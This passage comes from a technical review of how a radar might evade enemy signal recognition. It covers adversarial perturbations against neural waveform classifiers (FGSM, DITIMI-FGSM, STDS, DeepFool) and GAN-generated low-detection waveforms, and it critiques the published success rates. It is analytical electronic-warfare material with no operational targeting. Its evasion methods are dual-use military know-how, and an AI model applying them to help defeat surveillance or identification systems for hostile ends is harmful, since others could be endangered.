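where λ is the wavelength. At 6,200 MHz the wavelength is 4.84 cm, so cutting the PRI from 1 ms to 0.7 ms raises the limit from 12.1 to 17.3 metres per second. Multiplying the two limits gives cλ/8, which does not contain the PRI. At a fixed frequency, a radar with a single PRI can therefore extend one limit only by reducing the other.

Radars often resolve this range ambiguity by sending batches of pulses at different PRIs. The target at 120 km appears at 120 km in the 1 ms batch and at 15 km in the 0.7 ms batch. The first reading fits a true range of 120 or 270 km and the second fits 15, 120 or 225 km, so the radar picks 120 km, the only range that fits both. A radar that already works like this can vary its PRIs to confuse a listener with little extra difficulty. Changing the interval after every pulse is harder, because the usual calculation of speed assumes equal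 spacing.

*The Intelligent Evolution of Radar Signal Deinterleaving* (2025), a review of pulse-sorting methods, reports that histogram methods typically fail once the PRI varies randomly by more than 10 to 15% of its mean. If the mean is 1 ms and the PRI varies by 15% either way, the shortest interval is 0.85 ms, which reduces the unambiguous range from 150 km to 127.5 km. The operator could restore the 150 km range by raising the mean to 1.18 ms, but the radar would then send 15% fewer pulses at each target in the same time.

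### Frequency, pulse width, power and scan

The transmitter and antenna work only within a certain band, and other users may already occupy part of it. Changing frequency within that band can make the radar harder to jam, but changing it between pulses interferes with measuring speed. A shift of 40 MHz alters the echo's phase by a full turn for every 3.75 metres of range, so the radar can no longer attribute a phase change to the target's motion. Radars that need accurate speeds therefore usually keep one frequency for a whole batch of pulses.

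Pulse width affects both the shortest and the longest range at which a radar can detect a target. A radar that transmits and receives through one antenna usually cannot receive during its own pulse, so a 10 µs pulse hides targets closer than 1.5 km and a 50 µs pulse hides those closer than 7.5 km. Shortening the pulse reduces this blind zone but leaves less energy in the echo. Halving the width at the same peak power cuts the detection range by about 16%, because the echo's energy falls with the fourth power of distance.

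Halving the transmitted power has the same effect on the radar. It reduces the listener's range more, by 29%, because a signal travelling one way weakens only with the square of distance. Lower power makes the radar harder to detect but doesn't make it resemble another type.

The main drawback of changing the scan is a longer time between looks in the same direction. A radar that searches a 90° sector with a 2° beam, sending 20 pulses 1 ms apart in each direction, takes 0.9 seconds per search. Sending 40 pulses in each direction would double that, and an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second would cover 540 metres between looks. A radar with an electronically steered beam can search in a random order in the same total time, but the gap between looks is almost 1.8 seconds for a direction that comes first in one search and last in the next. A radar with a rotating antenna can vary its scan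 much less, because its beam points wherever the motor has turned it.

Designers of LPI radars have long accepted some of these drawbacks. In *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning*, Ziemann and Metzler (2024) note that the traditional ways to avoid detection, which also include changing frequencies and scanning irregularly, often reduce range or resolution, or make the radar more complex and expensive. An attack computed on PDWs must stay within the same hardware limits, for instance by clipping each altered value to the range the radar can produce.

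### Why the amplitude has to stay constant

A high-power amplifier is most efficient near saturation, where a stronger input no longer produces a stronger output. Blunt, Cook and colleagues, in *Polyphase-Coded FM (PCFM) Radar Waveforms, Part I*, explain that high-power radars need this efficiency and should therefore keep the amplitude constant throughout the pulse. If the amplitude varies, the saturated amplifier distorts the signal and spreads some of it into other frequencies, and less energy reaches the target. In a dissertation on radar waveforms, McCormick (2018) still treats constant amplitude as a prerequisite for high-power radar. For samples xₙ, the condition is

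|xₙ| = A for every n,

where A is a fixed amplitude.

The fast gradient sign method generally breaks this condition because it moves both numbers in each complex sample by ε. With ε = 0.1, the sample (1, 0), which has an amplitude of 1, could become (1.1, 0.1), with an amplitude of 1.105, or (0.9, 0.1), with an amplitude of 0.906, depending on the signs. A fully saturated amplifier would transmit both at the same amplitude and keep only their phase shifts, of 5.2° and 6.3°. That removes about half of the change's power, and what remains may no longer fool the classifier.

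Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, take the point of view of a radar transmitter but do not require the signal to have a constant amplitude. One method changes each pixel of a time-frequency image by at most 10 brightness levels. Another changes the data behind the image and converts the result back into a signal, whose amplitude can vary. They leave tighter limits on the signal itself to future work. Xing and colleagues limit how much each sample can change, which also allows the amplitude to vary. That matters less here because a jamming signal made of overlapping copies of a pulse does not have a constant amplitude anyway.

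An attacker can avoid the problem by changing only the phase:

x′ₙ = xₙ · exp(jφₙ).

If the phase of every sample shifts by the same angle φ in either direction, the perturbation-to-signal ratio is 4 sin²(φ/2). A ratio of −20 dB allows a shift of 5.7° per sample, and −10 dB allows 18.2°. Waveform designers already work with similar limits. *Towards Dual-functional Radar-Communication Systems* (2017) combines constant amplitude with a limit on how far the new waveform may differ from a reference such as a chirp.

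The phase also has to change smoothly. Abrupt jumps spread energy over frequencies that the transmitter does not pass, so the emitted pulse differs from the calculated one. Blunt and colleagues converted a phase code into a continuous path and compared the intended waveforms with the output of a real amplifier in the laboratory. An attacker would need a similar check, because the classifier receives the emitted pulse. Mohr, in *Design and Evaluation of Stochastic Processes as Physical Radar Waveforms*, warns that designing a new waveform for each pulse can take a lot of computation if it must also have constant amplitude, a contained spectrum and low false peaks after compression.

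### What a changed code does to the echo

In communications, engineers can express the cost of an altered signal in bit errors. In one of Flowers and colleagues' simulations, a transmitter using two-phase modulation needed about 2 dB more power, or 58%, to keep its error rate unchanged with a perturbation at −8 dB. A radar has no bits to lose. Its costs appear in the ambiguity function, which measures how well a waveform separates targets in range and velocity:

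A(τ, F) = ∫ s(t) s*(t − τ) exp(j2πFt) dt.

Here s is the pulse, the star denotes the complex conjugate, τ is a difference in delay and F is a difference in Doppler shift. The magnitude of A shows how strongly a filter set for one range and speed responds to a target at another. For many tasks the ideal shape is a "thumbtack", with one narrow peak and low values everywhere else.

Suppose the operator reverses the third chip of the Barker code + + + − +, so that it becomes + + − − +. For a stationary target, the result depends on the filter in the radar's receiver:

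| Code | Receiving filter | Highest false peak, relative to main peak | Loss of SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Matched to the original | −14.0 dB | None |
| Altered | Matched to the original | −3.5 dB | 4.4 dB |
| Altered | Matched to the altered code | −4.4 dB | None |
| Altered | Least-squares filter, 15 values | −27.7 dB | 4.4 dB |

A radar that kept its old filter would lose 4.4 dB of SNR. But the radar has a copy of the altered code, so it can match the filter to that code and recover the full main peak. The false peaks could still hide a small target beside a large one. Blunt and colleagues describe a longer filter, typically two to four times the length of the pulse, that suppresses such peaks but also weakens the main one. The 15-value filter in the table, three times as long as the code, nearly eliminates the false peaks, but its loss of 4.4 dB would cut the radar's detection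 range by about 22%.

Reversing one chip in five is a large change, at −1 dB relative to the signal. Turning each sample's phase by no more than 5.7° degrades performance much less. Even if the radar kept its old filter, the main peak would lose at most 0.04 dB of power, although the false peaks could grow by up to a tenth of the main peak's amplitude. Simulations by Xing and colleagues also suggest that small changes can survive pulse compression. Their altered jamming signals lost no peak power in the victim radar's filter, and the background rose no more than the radar's detector tolerates.

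A new code can weaken the echo after filtering or require more computation when the target is moving. An aircraft approaching at 300 metres per second shifts a 6,200 MHz echo by 12.4 kHz. A 50 µs chirp that sweeps 40 MHz still compresses well, and the shift moves the target's apparent range by only 2.3 metres. If the operator replaces the chirp with a phase code of the same length, the Doppler shift turns the phase by 0.62 of a cycle during the pulse, and a filter set for a stationary target loses 6.4 dB. The radar can run several filters for different speeds, which takes more computation. Designers can also account for these effects earlier, as Ziemann and Metzler do by penalising poor ambiguity functions while training a network to generate waveforms.

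### What the waveform cannot change

Changing the waveform does not move the radar. USAFA ECE's *Angle of Arrival*, a course reading from the US Air Force Academy, explains how a receiver can find the direction of a signal from its phase at two antennas. If the antennas are a distance d apart and the signal arrives at an angle θ from straight ahead, the phase difference is

Δφ = (2πd / λ) sin θ.

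If a receiver's two antennas are half a wavelength apart at 6,200 MHz, a radar transmitting at that frequency from 30° produces a phase difference of 90° between them. If the radar moves to 6,240 MHz, the phase difference becomes 90.6°. The receiver also measures the new frequency, so it uses the new wavelength and still calculates 30°. Changing the radar's code affects the signal at both antennas in the same way, so the phase difference stays the same.

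The listener can also estimate the radar's location, by combining bearings from several places or arrival times at several receivers, and check whether that location fits the reported type. The operator could mislead that check only by moving the radar or having another transmitter send the signal from somewhere else.

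## Can a slightly altered pulse fool a waveform classifier?

In simulation, an attacker who has a copy of a waveform classifier can fool it almost every time by slightly altering the signal. The alteration may need only a hundredth of the signal's power. Attacks on networks the attacker has never seen succeed less often, and their success rates are harder to interpret. Most of the experiments used communication signals, where the classifier identifies the modulation of a transmission from its samples, much as a radar classifier identifies the modulation of a pulse.

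### Early attacks on communication signals

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) attacks a convolutional network that distinguishes 11 modulations. Each input is a recording of 128 complex samples, and the training data came from a public collection of 220,000 such recordings, all simulated.

Their first attack is white-box. For each possible wrong label, the attacker computes the gradient that leads towards that label, then searches along it for the shortest step that changes the network's answer. The attacker keeps the cheapest of these steps. Sadeghi and Larsson measured its power against the receiver's noise as well as against the signal. In decibels, the two measures differ by the SNR:

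perturbation-to-noise ratio = perturbation-to-signal ratio + SNR.

If the signal is 10 dB above the noise and the change is 10 dB below the signal, the change is as strong as the noise. Changes of about that strength fooled the network every time at all three SNRs tested.

This attack needs a new calculation for every recording, but a second attack uses one universal change for all recordings. The attacker computes the gradients for a random set of recordings, stacks them in a table and takes the first principal component, which is roughly the direction the gradients have most in common. At −10 dB relative to the signal, the universal change halved the network's accuracy, while random noise of the same power did much less damage. Sadeghi and Larsson then computed a universal change on a surrogate network of a different design and shifted it by a random number of samples. This version worked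 about as well as the white-box one.

That last result, which looks like what a radar's operator would need, was obtained under conditions that favored the attacker. Flowers and colleagues point out that the attacker had the target's whole training set and that nothing disturbed the change on its way to the classifier. In one respect, however, the operator's task is easier, because a radar repeats a few known pulses and needs one change for each, while a universal change has to work on 11 modulations carrying random data.

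Flowers and colleagues attacked a similar network on the same data with the fast gradient sign method and ran the equal-power noise control. At −10 dB, the calculated change lowered accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to have the same effect. They also compared networks that read 128, 256 and 512 samples. The network with the longest input was the most accurate when the change was very weak but the least accurate once it was stronger than −15 dB, which fits the earlier arithmetic on long inputs. If the trend holds for radar, a classifier that reads all 1,200 samples of a 10 µs pulse would be more accurate in noise but easier to attack than one that reads fewer.

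The network often mistook a signal for a similar one. In one example, it classified a two-phase signal as a more complex modulation of the same family, and in another it classified a signal with 16 symbols as the version with 64. A targeted attack can cause confusion between less similar signals. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, a 2019 paper on detecting such attacks, gives the example of a classifier mistaking a simple two-phase signal for OFDM, which spreads data over many carriers at once. A comparable error in radar would be mistaking a chirp for a Barker code.

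### Turning an altered picture back into a pulse

Many radar classifiers take time-frequency images as input, so an attacker can start by altering the image. Ma and colleagues did this with simulated Barker, Costas and linear-FM (chirp) signals at SNRs from −10 to 10 dB. They computed the alterations using five surrogate networks, then tested them on four smaller networks often used on mobile devices. All nine were standard image-recognition designs.

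Their image attack, DITIMI-FGSM, repeats the fast gradient sign method in many small steps and adds three measures to keep the change from fitting the surrogate too closely. In each round, it first applies a random transformation to the image with a set probability. It then blends each pixel's gradient with those of its neighbours, so that the change depends less on exact position. Finally, it adds the result to a decaying total of the earlier gradients, called momentum, which steadies the direction of the steps:

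gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + (W ∗ ∇L) / ‖W ∗ ∇L‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

Here W is the grid of weights that blends neighbouring pixels, μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and α is the step size, one brightness level out of 255. The clip limits the change to 10 levels per pixel.

The attack produces an altered image, which a radar cannot transmit. The short-time Fourier transform used to make the image gives a complex number z = a + jb for each moment and frequency, but the image shows only its magnitude, √(a² + b²). The values 3 + 4j, 5 and −5j all have a magnitude of 5 and produce the same pixel, although they belong to waves with different phases. Without the phase, the attacker cannot tell which wave to send. The altered colours may also not correspond to any signal strength, because the colour map assigns one colour to each strength, while the attack changes the red, green and blue values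 separately.

Ma and colleagues therefore designed a second attack, STDS, which keeps a and b throughout. The software computes the image from a and b, passes it to the network, and traces the gradient back through the colour map and the magnitude to a and b. It then changes a and b rather than editing the image directly. Because the complex values are still complete at the end, the inverse transform can turn them into a signal.

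For z = a + bj, the gradients with respect to a and b equal the gradient with respect to the magnitude multiplied by a/|z| and b/|z|. A small step along the gradient therefore changes the magnitude of z but not its phase. For example, to raise the magnitude of 3 + 4j from 5 to 5.5, the attack changes the value to 3.3 + 4.4j, which has the same phase.

The transform works on overlapping stretches of the signal, so a set of altered values may not match any possible signal. In that case, the inverse transform produces a signal that matches them only approximately, and the image a listener computes from it differs somewhat from the one the attacker designed. A fair test therefore scores the attack on the recomputed image.

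The attack also starts from the received signal, including its noise. A radar's operator may be able to estimate the strength of the noise in a foreign receiver, but cannot know its value at each instant. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB, that noise makes up most of the classifier's input.

The size of the change is also hard to judge. Ma and colleagues give an average of 2.286 in image units, which can't be converted to a perturbation-to-signal ratio without the signal's size on the same scale. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this in their attack on a signal-detection network. They use an inequality between the energy of a change in the time-frequency values and its energy in the signal, so limiting one also limits the other.

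### What a success rate of two thirds could mean

Ma and colleagues compared their two attacks with three established ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. They ran each attack from five surrogates against four unknown networks, giving 20 transfer results per attack. The averages and counts in the table are calculated from the published results.

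| Attack | Success on the surrogate itself | Average success on unknown networks | Results within one point of 66.67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5–63% | 41.8% | 6 of 20 |
| PGD | 95–100% | 35.1% | 3 of 20 |
| CW | 100% | 21.4% | 1 of 20 |
| DITIMI-FGSM | 100% | 63.3% | 12 of 20 |
| STDS | 80–100% | 58.8% | 9 of 20 |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, every method except FGSM nearly always succeeded, though STDS reached only 80% on one surrogate. The transfer results are oddly clustered. Of the 100 results, 31 lie within one percentage point of 66.67%, and only two lie more than a point above it. If success rates depended on how similar two networks are, they would normally be spread more evenly.

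The attack would produce this number if it simply made the network answer "chirp" every time on a test set with equally many Barker, Costas and chirp signals. The network would be wrong on all the Barker and Costas signals and right on all the chirps, so the attack would count as successful on exactly two thirds of the set.

The exact error rates are consistent with this. Nearly all of the 80 results for the four image attacks are multiples of 1/600, which suggests 600 test images, perhaps 200 of each waveform. Eleven of the 80 are exactly 66.67%, or 400 errors out of 600. The results for STDS are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test signals. If those were split 34, 33 and 33 among the three classes, there would be 66 or 67 errors, and nine of the 20 results are exactly 67%. Random guessing among three labels would also be wrong two thirds of the time on average, but over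 600 images its error rate would typically differ from that by about two points, so it would seldom produce the same figure repeatedly.

This is only a possible reading, because the paper does not state how many signals of each class the test contained or which wrong labels the networks gave. The same figure would result if the network confused Barker and Costas signals with each other and always recognised chirps. A table of true labels against predicted labels would show which reading is correct.

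Some results do not fit the single-label reading. DITIMI-FGSM computed on the surrogate ResNet18 fooled EfficientNet 84% of the time. In a separate test of transfer within two families of related networks, seven of 72 results exceeded two thirds by more than a percentage point. The highest for DITIMI-FGSM was 96.83%, between VGG11 and VGG13, versions of one design with different numbers of layers. If the classes were equally frequent, those networks must have misclassified signals from all three. An operator who correctly guessed the listener's type of network could therefore fool it much more often than one who did not.

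If the single-label reading is right, the attack would help only some radars evade recognition. A radar that transmits Barker pulses would benefit when the listener's network labels everything a chirp, but one that already transmits chirps would gain nothing from altering them. The operator also could not choose the false label, so the radar would impersonate a particular type only by luck.

The rates are harder to interpret because two measurements are missing. One is the networks' accuracy on unaltered signals. For three of the four unknown networks, at least one attack had a success rate below 0.5%, so those networks probably made few errors on clean images. EfficientNet's error rate never fell below 32%, so many of the attacks' apparent successes could be mistakes it would have made anyway.

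The equal-power noise control is also missing, and the FGSM results show why it matters. FGSM perturbations computed on the surrogate, ConvNeXt, fooled ConvNeXt itself only 5% of the time, but they fooled EfficientNet 66% of the time and MobileNet 57%. Since they rarely fooled the network they were designed for, the calculation is unlikely to explain their success on the other two. EfficientNet and MobileNet may be sensitive to any disturbance of that size, in which case random noise could have fooled them about as often.

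### Attacks on an unknown network

The CW attack fooled its own surrogate every time but had the lowest average success rate on the unknown networks. The same trade-off appears in other experiments. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) compares FGSM with DeepFool, which moves step by step towards the nearest decision boundary. The experiments gave the attacker less and less knowledge of a classifier of communication protocols.

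When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and altered the pulse at −12.1 dB, DeepFool cut accuracy to 8.1% and FGSM cut it to 12.8%. FGSM was more effective when the attacker had to use a surrogate. With a surrogate that differed from the target only in the random starting values of its training, accuracy was 19.7% under FGSM and 38.4% under DeepFool. When the attacker knew less, accuracy was 35.6% under FGSM and 58.0% under DeepFool, even though DeepFool used more power. The attacker who knew least still cut accuracy to 48.4% with FGSM. Zhang and colleagues explain that DeepFool relies heavily on the exact location of the decision boundary, which a surrogate gets slightly wrong.

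The cruder method therefore transfers better to another network, because it does not stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary, which may lie elsewhere in the target network. A radar's operator cannot check the result, and so has good reason to prefer a change that works moderately well on many networks to one that works perfectly on a single surrogate.

Xing and colleagues built this preference into their attack on jamming classifiers inside a radar. In each round, the method cuts the signal into three pieces at random points and distorts each piece separately, using the random shifts, noise and phase rotations described earlier. It averages the gradient over ten such versions. A momentum method without these distortions fooled its own surrogate 93% of the time and other networks 44% of the time. The full method fooled the surrogate 85% of the time and other networks 67% of the time.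 Cutting the signal contributed much of the gain on other networks, because applying the same distortions to the whole signal fooled them only 47% of the time.

The 67% average here probably has a different explanation from the results of the previous experiment. This test had ten equally frequent classes, so a network that gave every signal the same label would be wrong 90% of the time. All nine networks also classified more than 98% of unaltered signals correctly, so ordinary errors account for very little of the 67%.

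The success rate depended heavily on the listener's choice of network. Changes computed on convolutional networks fooled recurrent networks 77% of the time but transformers only 53%. Changes computed on recurrent networks fooled transformers 43% of the time. An operator who does not know whether the listener uses a transformer can therefore expect a success rate anywhere from below half to above three quarters, even with a surrogate trained on the same kind of simulated data as the target.

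Each altered signal took 0.8 seconds to compute, which Xing and colleagues consider too slow for a jammer that has to respond within microseconds. The delay would matter less for a radar that alters its own pulses, because its designers know the waveforms in advance and could spend days altering each one, then store the results. Work on radar pulses themselves is continuing, and Xing and colleagues cite a multi-model attack on neural radar signal recognition that Bao, Zhang and colleagues published in 2026.

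### Spending less power on the change

An attacker can spread the change over the samples in different ways, some of which need less power than others. In the four-number example from the introduction to adversarial examples, the input is (0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1), the weights are (1, −2, 0.5, −1.5), and the attacker has to bring the weighted total from 0.95 down to zero.

| How the attacker spreads the change | Change to each number | Power relative to the signal |
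|---|---|---|
| Only the most influential number | 0, 0.475, 0, 0 | −3.1 dB |
| Every number by the same amount | −0.19, 0.19, −0.19, 0.19 | −5.0 dB |
| In proportion to the weights | −0.13, 0.25, −0.06, 0.19 | −5.8 dB |

Saliency-map attacks resemble the first row. A saliency map scores how strongly each input element influences the network's output, and the attacker alters the highest-scoring elements. *Adversarial Deception on Deep-Learning Based Radio Waveforms Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) uses such a map to place small changes in radar and communication waveforms. In its simulations, the classifier became less accurate whether the signal was strong or weak compared with the noise.

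Altering a few samples leaves most of the pulse unchanged, but a large change to one sample is an abrupt jump that a radar transmitter cannot reproduce exactly.

FGSM corresponds to the second row, and the third row gives the smallest total power that works. *Low-Interception Waveform* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2022) aims for this minimum on communication signals. Its method follows the gradient for up to 100 rounds. After each round, it shrinks the size of the change by 5% if the network is already wrong and increases it by 5% otherwise, so the altered signal settles close to the decision boundary.

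Xie and colleagues attacked a network that identified 24 modulations with about 94% accuracy at high SNR. Under ideal conditions, a change at about −20 dB reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The best earlier attack they cite needed −5 dB for the same effect and left 50% accuracy at −20 dB. But these are white-box results, and a change that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to undo. When they added channel noise after the attack, it covered the small change. They then stopped the attack after ten rounds, which made the change less specific, and amplified the result tenfold. This reduced accuracy to about 15% with a change at about −10 dB, about ten times the power the attack needed without noise.

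These power figures may be too low for a radar. All three ways of spreading the change let the amplitude vary within the pulse, which a saturated amplifier does not allow. Restricting the attack to phase changes leaves fewer possible perturbations, so it may need more power for the same effect.

### Does the change survive reception?

The network never receives the exact numbers that the attacker calculated. The listener's receiver adds noise, tunes slightly off the true frequency, filters the signal, rounds each sample and may start recording at a different moment. If reception distorts the calculated change enough, the change could have no more effect than ordinary noise.

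Simulations by Flowers and colleagues partly support the objection. They used communication signals and a white-box attack that the sender adds to its own transmission. For a two-phase signal with a change at −8 dB, a listener with very good reception was wrong nearly every time, while a listener whose SNR was 10 dB was right about 20% of the time. In one example with a change at −10 dB, noise half as strong as the change was enough to restore the correct answer on average. Noise had no such effect in the examples of two more complex modulations. A distant listener can thus sometimes classify an altered signal better than a close listener can.

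Tuning errors also helped the listener. A frequency error of 0.1% of the sampling rate, the smallest tested, raised accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. That error turns the phase by about an eighth of a cycle over the network's 128 samples. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second towards a 6,200 MHz radar receives the pulses 6.2 kHz too high, but this Doppler shift turns the phase by only a sixteenth of a cycle over a 10 µs pulse. The listener's own error in estimating the centre frequency could easily be larger than the Doppler shift.

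Timing had a bigger effect. With a change at −12 dB, starting the recording four samples late raised the classifier's accuracy by 20 points. Delays of more than eight samples, the length of one data symbol, weakened the attack only slightly more. Radar receivers start recording when the power crosses a threshold, and noise makes the start time uncertain. At 120 million samples a second, an error of a tenth of a microsecond is 12 samples.

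In these tests, the change stayed aligned with the signal and only the listener's recording shifted. Zhang and colleagues used wireless protocols to simulate a harder case, in which a second transmitter sends the change out of step with the signal. With recordings of 512 samples, a misalignment of one sample weakened the attack considerably, and the attack kept weakening up to a misalignment of about 100 samples. Even then, the change did more damage than random noise of equal power. It also did more damage than noise of equal energy when 300 of its 512 samples were dropped.

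On the second dataset, with 128 modulation samples per recording, the weakest change did about as much damage as random noise once it was more than ten samples out of place. Stronger changes lost less of their advantage over noise. The objection is therefore correct for very faint changes from a badly synchronised transmitter, but it applies less as the attacker uses more power.

Xing and colleagues include random distortions when they calculate the change to a signal, which also helps the change survive reception. To test this, they took 256 altered jamming signals that fooled the network when undisturbed, then shifted them by up to 30 samples or rotated their phase by any angle. They counted only signals whose unaltered versions the network still recognised after the disturbance, so that errors caused by reception were not credited to the attack. All of these signals still fooled the network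 when altered, while the success rate of older methods fell to about 72% at some settings. The simulated disturbances did not include reflections from terrain or the Doppler effects of fast manoeuvres.

The listener's filters can also weaken a change that relies on rapid jumps between samples, because much of the change's energy lies outside the signal's band. *Dual-Domain Constraints*, a 2025 paper on communication signals, therefore shows both the waveform and the spectrum of the change when it compares five attack methods.

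The best evidence that an alteration can still work after passing through real equipment also comes from communications. Xie and colleagues first simulated conversion to 8-bit samples, which reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered signals from 94% to about 80%. Accuracy on altered signals rose from 15% to about 22%, so rounding weakened the attack slightly. They then sent both kinds of signal through a software-defined radio. After transmission at high SNR, the network recognised about 80% of the unaltered signals and about 15% of the altered ones. The equipment does not explain this gap of about 65 points, because both sets of signals passed through it.

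The attacker in that experiment had full knowledge of the network, and the change had about a tenth of the signal's power. The test therefore answers the objection about reception but does not show how well an attack on an unknown network would work over the same link. It also used a laboratory radio, whose amplifier can reproduce small variations in amplitude. A comparable radar test would send the altered pulse through a saturated high-power amplifier and record it on a receiver that sets its own frequency and start time. It would then use a network that was not involved in calculating the change to classify both the recording and pulses carrying random noise of the same power as the change.

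## Can a radar waveform be made to resemble background signals?

The attacks described so far target a classifier that has already received a pulse. A radar could instead try to keep the listener from detecting the pulse at all. If the detection software finds no pulse, it writes no PDW, so there is nothing to classify or match against the threat library. The radar's operator therefore doesn't need to know anything about the listener's classifier. A misclassified pulse, by contrast, still leaves a record of its bearing, arrival time and frequency, and an analyst can correct the label months later.

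A detector can find a pulse in a quiet band by measuring extra power, but a band full of phones and data links always contains power, so the detector must distinguish radar from the other signals. *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band* (2025) describes a system in which one network detects whether a radar is present among 5G signals and a second network then identifies its waveform. The first network is a binary classifier, and a radar that resembles the other signals can cause it to give the wrong answer.

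Ziemann and Metzler designed radar waveforms to resemble background signals. They call this goal low probability of detection, which is narrower than low probability of intercept (LPI) because it leaves out recognition. Their method generates a new waveform each time instead of slightly perturbing an existing pulse.

### A generator and a critic

The method uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator receives 512 random numbers and a recording of the current background, and produces a waveform of 1,024 complex samples. The critic receives either a generated waveform or a real background recording and scores it. The critic learns to score real recordings higher than generated ones, and the generator learns to produce waveforms that score higher. The critic takes five training steps for each generator step so that its scores remain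 useful for training the generator.

The gap between the average scores estimates how different the two sets of signals are:

W = max over D of { E[D(x | y)] − E[D(G(z | y) | y)] }.

Here D is the critic, G the generator, x a background recording, y a second recording of the same kind of background, z the random numbers, and E an average. Simply multiplying all the critic's scores could widen the gap, so the training includes a penalty that keeps the slope of the scores close to 1. With that restriction, W approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured by how much probability must move and how far.

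Ziemann and Metzler first tried the method on an easy background of 50,000 simulated chirps with bandwidths spread evenly over a range. The generated chirps covered the same range roughly evenly. This was a useful check because such networks sometimes produce only a few kinds of output that satisfy the critic, and a listener would soon learn to recognise a radar that repeated a few waveforms.

### The weight between concealment and sensing

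A waveform that passes for a data link may be poor at finding targets. The full objective therefore adds a loss for poor separation in range and velocity, computed from the ambiguity function:

L = W + η · (L_main + L_side).

L_side grows with every response away from the central peak, and it weights responses at zero Doppler shift more heavily, by a factor of 1,000 in the experiments. With L_side alone, the generator could lower the loss by weakening the whole pulse. L_main prevents this by penalising a central peak below a set height. The combined loss cannot reach zero, because the pulse's energy fixes the total volume under the squared ambiguity function. A better waveform can only spread the unwanted response more thinly or move it to ranges and speeds that matter less.

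The weight η sets how much sensing matters relative to concealment. Suppose one waveform has a W of 0.2 and an ambiguity loss of 5, and another has a W of 0.5 and an ambiguity loss of 2. If η is 0.05, the totals are 0.45 and 0.60, so training favours the first waveform, which is better hidden. If η is 0.2, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so training favours the second. Ziemann and Metzler trained the generator without the ambiguity loss until it stopped improving, then added the loss for another 3,000 rounds.

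### How often a detector found the pulses

The generated pulses were compared with 22 types of radar waveform from SIDLE, a simulated collection from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. SIDLE includes Barker codes, the P1 to P4 codes and other waveforms meant to be hard to detect. The background came from RadioML 2018.01A, a public collection of 24 types of communication signal. The generator was trained on half of this collection, and the test was how well its pulses could be hidden in the other half.

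The main detector was a ResNet-18 image-recognition network, trained separately from the critic to distinguish recordings of background alone from recordings that also held a radar pulse of equal power. Its training data included both generated and SIDLE waveforms. The paper's 2025 revision adds a cyclostationary detector, which looks for statistics that repeat at regular intervals. For example, a phase code with 1 µs chips can change phase only at multiples of 1 µs, and that regularity can be detectable even in heavy noise.

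In the first version, the ResNet-18 detected 20.8% of the generated pulses on average, and 99.7% of the pulses of the SIDLE type that was hardest to detect. Background-only examples apparently made up half of the training data, which would mean they outnumbered generated pulses by 23 to 1. Training on such data favors a "no radar" answer in uncertain cases. The revised version makes the comparison fairer by fixing the false-alarm rate at 1%, but the result hardly changes: the detector found 19.5% of the generated pulses and more than 95% of the pulses of nearly every SIDLE type.

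The abstract claims a reduction in detectability of up to 90%, compared with up to 67% in an earlier conference paper, *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ziemann and Metzler, 2023). The drop in detection rate from 99.7% to 20.8% is a reduction of 79%, and a 90% reduction would require a rate of about 10%. The 90% figure therefore describes a better case than the average, and the paper does not show how it was calculated. Results had a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points over ten runs.

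Rescaling every recording to the same power helped the radar avoid detection. Adding a pulse as strong as the background doubles the total power, but the detector could not use that increase after the rescaling. In steady random noise, the average power of 1,024 independent samples typically varies by only about 3%, so a simple power meter would detect a doubling immediately. The rescaling is more reasonable in a busy band, where signals constantly switch on and off and a doubling of power is not unusual.

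### Noise hides better in noise

When the communication signals in the background were no stronger than the noise around them, the detector found 13% of the generated pulses. It found pulses of white noise less often than it raised false alarms, so it effectively missed them. Ziemann and Metzler regard white noise as the best waveform for such a background, and the generator had evidently not quite learned to produce it. Noise radars, which transmit random signals, long predate this method.

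The critic's method may explain part of the difference. It compares a generated waveform alone with the background, whereas the listener receives the two added together. Adding noise to noise just makes stronger noise, but adding two structured signals can produce a signal unlike either one. For example, if two two-phase signals that take the values +1 and −1 are in step, their sum takes the values −2, 0 and +2, which neither signal has alone. Even a perfect imitation of a data link can therefore be detectable when it overlaps with a real one.

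*Sensing Security Oriented OFDM-ISAC Against Multi-Intercept Threats* (2025) describes a way to make a signal resemble noise. Base stations use the signal for both communication and sensing, and an aircraft tries to intercept it by measuring power and by cyclostationary analysis. The designer does not know how the aircraft combines the two measurements, so the method both keeps the power reaching the aircraft low and makes the signal's repeating statistics approach those of white noise. White noise would probably be a worse disguise among strong communication signals, because it fills parts of the band that those signals leave empty, so imitating them could work better there.

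### What the ambiguity results show

Ziemann and Metzler compared the width of the central peak, the height of the highest false peak and the total response at wrong Doppler shifts. Raising η, the weight on the ambiguity loss, improved all three and made the pulses easier to detect, as intended. Even at the highest η they tried, the ResNet-18 detected the pulses less often than it detected the SIDLE waveforms.

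More surprisingly, the generated waveforms matched or beat the SIDLE ones on these measures without any ambiguity loss. Their values were also close to those of the background signals. This is probably because communication signals carry data that look random, and a random sequence matches a shifted copy of itself poorly, which is a desirable property in a radar waveform.

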